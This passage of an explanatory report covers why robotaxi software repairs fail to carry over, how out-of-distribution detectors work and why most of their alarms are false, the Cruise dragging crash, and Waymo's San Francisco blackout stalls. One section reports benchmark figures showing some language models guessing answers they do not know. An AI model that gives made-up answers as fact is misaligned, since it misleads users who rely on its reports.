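On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed freeway lanes, and the other was for intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the hand-signal update on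 November 6 but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

### Why a repair may not carry over

The most obvious explanation is that engineers defined the class of failures too narrowly. There is direct evidence of this for school buses. The public wants the cars never to pass a stopped school bus, but the recall covered only passes with one particular cause, and the pass on January 12 had a different one. NHTSA's query is meant to find out how many of the later passes had each cause, which is unknown.

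This explanation fits the freeway failures less well. Waymo's June repair was aimed at construction zones in general, which should have included the lanes that three cars entered on November 9, since cones marked them as closed for construction. The software may have been trained to recognize closures like those in the spring and missed a different arrangement of cones, or it may again have given another hazard priority over the cones. Both are conjectures, because the reason the June repair didn't cover these cases is not public.

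The parking-lot session may have had a similar weakness, though this too is conjecture. It showed the cars how seven makes of bus look, but a parking lot has no oncoming lanes and few impatient drivers. The January 12 incident happened on a five-lane road, where four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo car waited. If the remaining errors depended on what other traffic was doing, examples of buses in a parking lot would not have corrected them.

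The same object or signal can require different responses depending on context. Drivers can normally overtake a slow patrol car with care, but during a traffic break they must stay behind it. An officer's raised hand still applies after a truck has pulled in front of the officer. It is documented that the officer was hidden from view. The software may have dropped the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer, but this is an inference from the outcome.

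Hogan sees both failures as signs of a broader problem, which is that driving is a social activity in which people improvise rules and others work out what those people want. If so, mining examples of traffic breaks will improve how the system handles traffic breaks but do little for the next improvised arrangement. Others might argue that a system trained on enough such scenes could learn the general habit of following whoever is directing traffic. Both recalls involve too few scenes to show which view is right.

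A repair can also disrupt behaviour that used to be right. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so an adjustment that makes the car wait longer behind school buses can also make it wait behind a parked bus with its lights off. Waymo's August 2025 release is a documented case of this kind of side effect, though it may not have involved retraining. Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do, and cars that had been waiting for school buses stopped doing so. There is no public evidence that the later repairs had side effects.

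Koopman's more specific suspicion concerns end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions, without separate perception and planning programs that engineers can inspect and correct one at a time. If such a network learns an unwanted behavior, it may be very hard to work out which training examples would remove it. Koopman labels this speculation, and Waymo's account of the original school-bus defect points instead to an identifiable conflict between a prediction method and a rule about priority.

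Several of the failures in the filings involve the software's priorities. In the school-bus recall, the software prioritized keeping out of the bus's way over staying stopped. On the Bay Area freeway, it could prioritize avoiding other hazards over avoiding the cones. In the Texas flood described in the last section, the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove in. In at least the first and third cases, the software detected the danger but gave it the wrong weight. Developers who search their logs only for objects that the car failed to detect would miss these errors. They would do better to search for times when the car detected a hazard and moved towards it anyway.

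### Taking the cars off the road in question

When a repair isn't ready or hasn't worked, a company can narrow the ODD. Waymo did this after the Texas flood with weather restrictions and map updates. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo says it changed the "approved scope of operation" on the day of the flood to exclude places and times with an elevated risk of flooded, higher-speed roads. NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended report describing the final remedy.

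The expected number of failures is the number of encounters multiplied by the chance of failing in each one. A repair lowers that chance, while a narrower ODD reduces the number of encounters. Cars that never use freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, however badly they would handle one. Narrowing the ODD is therefore quick and dependable, and it works even when nobody understands the cause of the failures.

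This approach depends on the company being able to draw the boundary in advance. A freeway is easy to mark on a map, but a flood is harder because a burst water main can cover a road on a dry day, when no weather control is active. Hogan raises a similar problem for freeways, where police may direct traffic onto a detour that leads to a road the car isn't allowed to use.

Passengers still make the same trips, but on city streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. Whether the change lowers total risk depends on how the cars perform on each kind of road.

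Narrowing the ODD also leaves the underlying weakness in place, so the same failures can recur when the ODD is widened again. In 2026 Waymo in effect tested each repair by returning to freeways, and both times more cars entered closed lanes. Waymo still drives on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, which lets it collect new examples and test repairs. This is a better way to discover that a repair has failed, because a person is ready to intervene. But 11 incidents in 40 days came from a fleet of thousands of cars, and a much smaller test fleet could drive for months without meeting a closure that it misreads. Waymo could find such closures sooner by deliberately routing test cars past known roadworks.

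### A low crash rate and repeated failures

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. The company reports that its cars, driving with no one at the wheel, have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. In a December 2025 statement about the school-bus recall, it said its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was one-twelfth the human rate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

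The method is to divide the number of crashes of a given severity by the miles driven, and compare the result with the rate for human drivers in the same areas. The independent study of about 50 million miles mentioned earlier found a smaller advantage for Waymo, with 68% fewer crashes. The gap may be smaller because the study covers crashes in general, and Waymo's largest advantage is in severe ones. These results suggest that the cars are considerably safer than human drivers on the streets where they mostly operate. Waymo's comparison is weaker evidence about freeways, because its main benchmark is passenger cars on city streets and the company's freeway service for the public began only in November 2025.

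Most of these failures did not hurt anyone. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour or the autumn closed-lane events, and it mentioned none in its June filing. The exception is the hand-signal recall, which followed a collision. Federal investigators are separately looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, but the car was not passing a school bus.

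Waymo's crash rate and its recalls measure different things. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and had driven nearly 200 million by February 2026. At that pace, they drove roughly 24 million miles between September 25 and November 14, when they received the 12 school-bus citations. At the human rate given earlier, 0.23 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have five or six serious crashes over that distance. At Waymo's rate of 0.01, its cars would be expected to have about 0.2.

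Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cars actually passed 50 buses in that time and that one pass in 100 seriously injures a child. That would add 0.5 expected serious crashes, for a total of 0.7, still far below the human figure. A fleet can therefore have a serious, repeated fault and remain much safer than human drivers overall, because the fault affects a tiny share of its miles. Similarly, each kind of surprise in the two-fleet example barely changes the total rate.

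The absence of collisions is weaker evidence of how dangerous each pass is. If none of the 25 passes recorded in Austin and Atlanta led to a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of a collision per pass. A risk far below that would still be unacceptable beside a school bus, so the record is consistent with either a trivial danger or a grave one.

Waymo's better argument is that a car passing a bus can still detect a child and brake. Whether it can stop in time depends on its speed. With a response time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 1.5 metres to stop from 5 mph and about 10 metres from 20 mph. If a child steps out from behind the bus 5 metres ahead, the car can stop in time at 5 mph but not at 20 mph. Buses have stop arms because drivers can't see that child in time, and a car's sensors often can't either.

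This is also why regulators act on violations before anyone is injured. The DMV based its ban on repeated entries into zones where workers and equipment were present, and did not need to dispute Waymo's crash statistics. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They are rare relative to the miles driven, but a low average rate does little to protect road workers when a car enters the lane where they are working.

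## Recognising an unfamiliar situation while operating

A software repair comes too late for the first car to meet a new hazard, so that car has to recognise the danger itself. The usual tool is an out-of-distribution detector, a program that compares each input with the data the driving software learned from and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* presents these detectors as the way to monitor for ISO 21448's unknown and hazardous scenarios while the car is driving.

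Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors measure only unfamiliarity, so they can miss other kinds of problems. Waymo's original school-bus defect was a conflict between priorities, and even a perfect OOD detector might not have flagged it.

### Three ways to score an input

Suppose a network sorts road signs into three classes: stop, give way and speed limit. For each image it calculates a raw score z for every class, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the stop sign,

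p₁ = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)].

The simplest detector uses the network's highest class probability as a measure of confidence and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. But the probabilities always add up to 1. In a network with three classes, a red balloon that belongs to none of them can still get a 99% probability of being a stop sign if it looks more like a stop sign than like the other two classes. The formula that converts raw scores into probabilities also discards their overall level. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 99%, and so do scores of 2, −3 and −4, although the evidence for every class is weaker.

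Some detectors therefore use the raw scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of the field, cites a comparison in which no score of this kind was best on every dataset and model, though the highest probability alone did best overall.

Low confidence can also have causes other than novelty. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, distinguishes natural variability, such as sensor noise, from missing knowledge, such as a gap in the training data. A blurred stop sign and a sign that was never in the training set may both produce low confidence, but the car may only need another look at the blurred one.

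A different kind of detector measures distance. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features, and engineers record the average and spread of each feature over the training images. If the features vary independently, the distance of a new image from the average is

D = √[(d₁/s₁)² + (d₂/s₂)² + …],

where d is the difference on each feature and s is that feature's standard deviation. This is the simplest case of the Mahalanobis distance. An image that differs by 5 units on a feature with a standard deviation of 5, and by 5 units on one with a standard deviation of 1, has a distance of √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. Dividing by the spread makes the unusual difference count for more.

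But the network learned its features to tell signs apart, so they may leave out whatever makes the scene unusual. If no feature reflects whether the pole is fixed in the ground, a loose pole adds nothing to D. Hodge and colleagues call this a "feature gap", in which two objects differ greatly in meaning but share the texture and shape that the network uses.

Engineers can also train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. The outputs often differ widely when the networks encounter something the training data doesn't cover, such as a flooded road. But the networks will agree on a mistake they all learned from the shared data. For example, five networks could all make the mistake about yellow clothing that Koopman's team found in one. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and similar approximations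 useful for checking a system before release, but inadequate for most safety-critical uses during operation.

### Setting the threshold

Whichever score they use, engineers must choose a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. One way to do this is split conformal calibration, in which they rank the scores of familiar scenes that the network was not trained on. With 999 such scenes, an engineer who wants at most 5% false alarms sets the threshold at the 950th lowest score. A new familiar scene is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most 50 in 1,000. Researchers have calibrated OOD detectors with methods of this kind, according to *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings*.

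The guarantee covers only false alarms, and only while familiar scenes keep resembling the calibration set. Perhaps one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar in natural driving, so people would have to check about a million scenes to find a hundred examples for measuring how many unfamiliar scenes the detector catches.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones, and that out of a million scenes, 100 are unfamiliar and 999,900 are familiar.

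| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about one in 530, because the detector's modest error rate applies to a very large number of ordinary scenes.

A car that assessed one scene per second and stopped at every alarm would stop needlessly about every 20 seconds of driving, or roughly every 220 metres at 25 mph. A truly unfamiliar scene would occur only about once every three hours. The car would be useless as a taxi and dangerous to drivers behind it.

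Catching more of the unfamiliar scenes barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even a detector that caught all of them would be right only once in 501 alarms if it also flagged one familiar scene in 20. For half the alarms to be real, that false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Engineers can lower it that far by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar scenes. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that allows one false alarm per 10,000 familiar scenes catches only a third of the unfamiliar ones, and three in four alarms are still false.

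Waiting for three alarms in a row looks more promising, though it uses up time in which the car could brake. If errors in successive scenes were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur only once in 8,000 times, and the detector would still catch 86% of unfamiliar scenes. In practice, false alarms tend to repeat, because the odd shadow that set off one is usually still there a moment later.

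How much harm a false alarm does also depends on the response. Easing off the accelerator 180 times an hour would be irritating, but stopping in a traffic lane is itself hazardous, as the next section discusses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) aims to raise safety without reducing the system's availability. Its experiments therefore score a monitor separately on whether it detects conditions that make the car's perception untrustworthy and whether it intervenes only when a misperception is hazardous. For example, the car does not need to brake if it overlooks a parked van in a side street it is not going to enter.

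### What researchers have tested on vehicles

Hodge and colleagues reviewed dozens of detection techniques but found only limited work on verifying them for safety-critical use. Researchers often mistake a detector's accuracy for a measure of safety, but a detector that is right 99% of the time can still fail often enough to cause serious hazards. Test results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the researchers chose, and a detector that does well on those may do poorly on others.

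Inputs far from the training data are easier to detect than inputs close to it. For a network trained on European traffic signs, a photograph of a cow is far away and an unusual European sign is close. Large pretrained models have narrowed the gap. One study in the review used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and it detected close cases with over 90% accuracy when the researchers gave it the names of the outlier classes. This only partly solves the problem of unknown unknowns, because someone has to supply those names.

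Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, took a different approach called silent testing. The software under test runs in the background of a moving car and receives real sensor data, but cannot steer or brake. They first applied the method to a lane-marking detector, using images they had altered to cause errors, and identified the detector's difficult cases with their metrics. They then staged pedestrian crossings of varying danger on a road.

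In the field experiments, several virtual copies of the car started from different states. One copy might, for example, be travelling faster than the real car and have less room to stop, so a crossing that was harmless for the real car could be dangerous for the copy. Wang and colleagues report that the copies widened the range of situations tested and exposed unknown unsafe scenarios, especially ones in which the software was prone to detect objects that were not there. The researchers made the images and staged the crossings, so the results show that the method can work but do not give a detection rate for surprises in ordinary traffic.

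Silent testing largely avoids the false-alarm problem, because a false alarm doesn't stop a car in the road and an engineer needs only a few minutes to review the recording. However, the method helps later cars more than the car that encountered the situation.

Another option is to monitor conditions already known to cause trouble instead of trying to detect novelty. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car. It traces the hazard of failing to detect a pedestrian back to causes such as fog, rain, low sun and speed. As the car drives, a probabilistic network uses measurements of these conditions to keep updating an estimate of how far to trust the object detector. Simulations help refine the limits, and under one combination of light, fog and sun angle, the car stayed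 within its safe limits up to about 44 km/h. This monitor would respond to fog far more reliably than a general novelty detector, but it has no input for anything missing from the hazard analysis.

### SAIL-ON and novelty in Monopoly

DARPA, the US defence research agency, took a broader approach to the problem in 2019 when it announced SAIL-ON, a programme to build AI systems that act appropriately in situations new to them. *NovPhy* (2023) explains that the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the world. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), DARPA had some teams build generators of novelty and others build agents to detect it, characterise it and adapt to it. The types of novelty ranged from new objects and actions to new relations, rules and goals.

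*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one team's agent did at the board game Monopoly against three programmed opponents, in trials run by an independent evaluator. Each trial had 100 games. The evaluator introduced a novelty in one game and kept it in all later games, and the agent had to detect that something had changed.

The agent's detection accuracy was 75% to 90% on one family of novelties but only 32% to 52% on the other two. Most rivals did worse, and in one category the best of them reached only 3%. These results are weak for a board game with fixed rules, where the agent could gather evidence over many games after the change, while a car may have only a second or two to detect one.

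The agent's success at detecting a change was only loosely related to its success at coping with it. It won 76% of games without novelty. With one of the hardest novelties, it won 82%, although its detection accuracy was only 32%. With another, its detection accuracy was higher, at 48%, but it won only 29% of games, well below the best competitor's 43%.

### Why no detector comes with a guarantee

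Better engineering could improve on those figures, but training data alone can't always show whether an unfamiliar situation is dangerous. Suppose the car in the earlier example, trained on dry roads and very wet roads, meets a damp road. Damp roads might be part of ordinary driving that the sample happened to miss, or they might carry a slippery film that the car has never had to handle. The training data could be identical in both cases, so a detector built from that data alone would respond in the same way and be wrong in one of them.

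*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems for detecting unfamiliar inputs and gives conditions under which such detection can be learned. If the same input could come from either familiar or novel data, no detector can be perfect. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even when familiar and novel data never overlap. It also extends the No Free Lunch theorem to novelty detection. The original theorem is, roughly, that no learning method beats all others on every possible problem.

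Practical novelty detectors depend on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, usually that they lie far apart in the network's feature space. This is reasonable for a flooded road but poor for a worker with a loose stop sign, because the worker and the sign are each familiar and only the combination is new.

A detector could instead look for new combinations of features, but its designers would have to decide how many features to compare at once. With the 20 yes-or-no features used earlier, a log of 100,000 scenes covers at most a tenth of the possible combinations, so a detector that flagged every new one could raise alarms constantly. Ordinary driving would soon cover most pairs of features, but a detector that compared only pairs would miss any danger that arises only when three features occur together. *Flyer Runtime Scenario Identification*, from the German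 research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes networks trained to separate relevant new scenarios from irrelevant ones, because test fleets have too little storage and bandwidth to keep everything.

Relevance is hard to judge because most unfamiliar scenes are probably harmless. Hodge and colleagues stress that an autonomous system can safely handle an unknown scenario, such as the ice-cream van in winter. If one unfamiliar scene in 20 were dangerous, the detector in the table would raise more than 10,000 alarms for each dangerous scene it caught.

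### How often language models guess

Language models have a related weakness that is easier to measure. When asked for a fact they don't know, they may make something up instead of admitting it. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark for this in November 2025 called AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company argues that ordinary grading encourages guessing because it doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a model gains by attempting every question. AA-Omniscience's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero, so a guess raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

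The benchmark also reports what the company calls a hallucination rate:

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + unattempted answers).

This is how often a model guessed on the questions it did not answer correctly. The figures for the two OpenAI models below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for the Google models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

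| Model | Reasoning setting | Date of results | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | November 17, 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | November 17, 2026 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | Late October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | Late October 2026 | 4% |

Suppose two models each answered 60 questions in 100 correctly. A rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers among the other 40, and a rate of 4% would mean fewer than two. A low rate is not enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. But the gap between 59% and 4% shows that leading models need not guess often. The rate can also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort. Those two figures predate the company's October revision of the questions, so they can't be compared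 directly with the table.

Recognising a new kind of situation is a different skill from recognising that you don't know a fact. When a user asks for a date, the question directs the model to the fact it may lack. An agent at work gets no such prompt. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to merge duplicate patient records, and two records share a surname, a birth date and an address because the patients are twins. The agent could correctly answer a question about whether twins share these details and still merge the records, because nobody asked. As with the stop sign, every element is familiar, and the danger comes from how they relate.

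The agent tests by Jia and colleagues come closer to measuring this skill, since the agent may have to open records to find the warning. They also show that failures do not always come from a lack of recognition, because the agent in the building-permit example had read the warning.

Factual tests also avoid the base-rate problem. If a model cannot answer 40% of the questions, a detector with the same 95% and 5% rates as the one in the car would be right in 93% of its alarms. But an agent may carry out thousands of routine steps for each new one. If one step in 10,000 were new, an agent that paused to ask at every alarm would ask its user about 530 questions for each one that mattered, and the user would probably stop reading them.

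## Safe fallback in the Cruise crash and the San Francisco blackout

When a driverless car detects a problem, it has to choose between continuing slowly, pulling over, and stopping where it is. Pulling over or stopping in place brings it to a minimal risk condition. The car can also request help from a remote assistant before or after it stops.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the engineering body SAE defines a minimal risk condition only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be minimal, and the best choice of fallback depends on what has happened.

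| Action | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | One of several cameras fails on a freeway just before an exit | Water covers the road ahead |
| Pull over | A tyre is losing air | Someone is under the car |
| Stop in lane | Someone is under the car | The car is just past a blind bend or outside a fire station |

The car makes this choice with the same sensors and software that may have just misread the scene.

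### Nine seconds in the Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, with a human-driven Nissan in the next lane. Koopman's account of what happened next draws on an investigation that Cruise commissioned, including a technical report by the consultancy Exponent. The public version is heavily redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming that it shows Cruise in the best possible light.

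After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are in seconds from the robotaxi's impact.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the robotaxi's lane while it accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
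| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
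| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) and, braking at 7 m/s², would have needed 4.8 metres to stop. She was 6.6 metres away, which left only about 0.2 seconds for any delay.

The robotaxi had more time to respond earlier. At −4.8 seconds the software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might collide. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman counters that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. A driver can slow down near a person stranded in traffic without foreseeing that the person will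 be thrown sideways.

The fallback began after the first stop. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the collision-detection software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. Carrier Management (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the software wrongly chose to pull over because it misidentified where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Pulling out of traffic would have been a reasonable response to a light side impact with another vehicle.

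Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this was what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

A much cruder check ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's motion, one wheel began to spin, and the software detected abnormal movement and slowed the car to a stop. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Like the comparison of planned and actual paths that Becker and colleagues suggested for black ice, this check did not need to identify the cause.

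Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. By then the car was already pulling over, having waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman thinks it should have stayed still until somebody had looked at the scene. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman speculates that this may have encouraged designers to make the car clear the lane quickly.

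Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. Cruise's crisis team first classed the event as a minor collision, and six hours passed before an internal message unambiguously mentioned the dragging. California's DMV said that Cruise did not disclose the dragging when they met the day after the crash, and it suspended the company's permits on October 24.

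### The repair, and a different order of steps

Cruise searched its driving records and ran simulations for about three weeks to find out how often the problem might recur. It estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

The November 2023 recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have stayed still in the same crash. Cruise described the triggering condition as a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", although its remote assistants had first seen the woman on the hood. Cruise did not publish the new software's rule, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair was too narrow. There is also no record of that software in driverless service. NHTSA closed its investigation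 in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had gone out of business (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

A Waymo car responded differently after it hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. It had been travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and NTSB reports that it came to rest in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. This was an easier case, because the child got up and walked to the side of the road. Still, it is safer for the car to stop and wait for a person to check the scene before it moves. An unnecessary wait usually delays the car by about a minute, whereas the harm from dragging someone can't be undone.

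Waiting has its own cost, however, and that cost grows quickly when hundreds of cars wait at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes they also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced this check out of caution in its early days, and that the check had worked well in smaller outages.

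According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave the state regulator, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At around 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark intersections until an assistant reached them. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park the cars or recall them to depots.

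The number of cars that stalled is not public. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That can't be right, because only 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., which makes the average almost two stops per car. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car.

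Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well. But SFCTA records that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Emergency workers had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed these delays to the same surge that had slowed help to the cars.

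Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. The timeline partly supports this. Waymo acted 55 minutes after requests surged, but nearly six hours after the first signals failed. A late suspension is also less effective because a car may have to cross more dark intersections to reach a depot.

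### A queue for help

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten minutes, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. The cars send 100 requests a minute, so the work requires

100 × 0.5 = 50 assistants,

all of them busy all the time. Because requests arrive in bursts, the company would need more than 50 to keep waits short. If each car normally asks once every two hours, about four assistants' worth of work is enough on an ordinary day. A company with 20 on duty would then look generously staffed.

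| Assistants | Answers per minute | Cars waiting in the queue | Wait before an answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0, if requests arrive evenly | None |
| 40 | 80 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 600 | 15 minutes |

In the last row, a car drives for 9.5 minutes between an answer and its next request, so 40 answers a minute keep 40 × 9.5 = 380 cars moving. Another 20 are getting an answer. The remaining 600 are in the queue, which clears at 40 a minute, so each waits 15 minutes. With only 40% of the staff it needs, the company has 62% of its fleet standing still.

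The calculation also leaves out how cars block one another on the street. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an assistant clears the second car in a line, that car still can't move until someone clears the first. Assistants who treat each car as a separate case may therefore answer requests in an order that doesn't free the road.

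Only some of the real figures are public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. At 30 seconds an answer, 70 people could handle 140 requests a minute, or one from each car every 21 minutes. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help. Seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose this to US Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that the company adds assistants to match demand, but another manager could not say how many it had added for surges.

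### When every car has the same problem

Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but in different ways and at different moments. A fleet of cars running the same program lacks this variety. In an interview with Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman calls the result a "common cause failure", in which a single gap in the software affects every car that meets the same condition. Even if 98% of the cars in a fleet of 1,000 cope with a blackout, 20 are still in trouble.

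That figure of 20 can describe two different risks. Suppose each car has an independent 2% chance of needing help at any moment. The number needing help will average 20 and almost never exceed 35, so a company can plan its staffing around it. Now suppose there is a 2% chance of a condition that stops all 1,000 cars at once. The average is still 20, but the company needs either no assistants or far more than it has. It can learn little about this second risk from records of ordinary days, however many it collects.

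A power outage can cut a car's connection as well as the traffic signals. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo blames the backlog of requests, not lost connections, but an earthquake could easily cause both. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that can't reach an assistant in time will usually pull over. Pulling over is sensible for one car, but much harder when several hundred are looking for kerb space on the same streets.

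Most of Waymo's changes reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more reason to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without asking. An alert warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example above, if cars had to ask at only one signal in five, the number of assistants needed would fall from 50 to 10. Reducing requests is quicker and more dependable than finding 40 more trained people on a Saturday evening. But if the marked region is wrong, every car inside it acts on the same mistake.

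The changes are also specific to blackouts. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes further episodes of Waymo cars in San Francisco stalling, running out of battery and having to be towed, the most notorious on July 4, 2026. Those stalls may have had different causes, but a fleet-wide disruption happened again within seven months of the blackout.

Regulators have focused on the response to these failures rather than their cause. Since July 1, 2026, California law has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Staff at the state's utilities commission also asked Waymo for more information on rider safety during operational disruptions, which the company supplied in May (CPUC, 2026). In Congress, Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

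Koopman would add a full-scale rehearsal. US airports must hold an emergency exercise every three years, with volunteers playing the injured, because a real trial exposes problems that nobody thought to check for, such as wrong phone numbers. A robotaxi company could cheaply rehearse part of its emergency response by having several hundred parked cars send requests at once and timing the answers.

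### Koopman's four requirements for remote help

Koopman believes that robotaxis operating outside tightly restricted conditions are not viable without remote assistants, and that the safety of remote assistance depends on four things.

The car has to detect when it needs human advice, which is the detection problem from the previous section. The Cruise car failed at this by moving before anyone could advise it.

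A live picture may not be enough for a remote assistant to understand the scene. Koopman's examples of what it might not show include whether a person on the ground was struck or tripped, and whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant may need to watch a recording of the preceding moments, which makes each answer slower and the queue longer.

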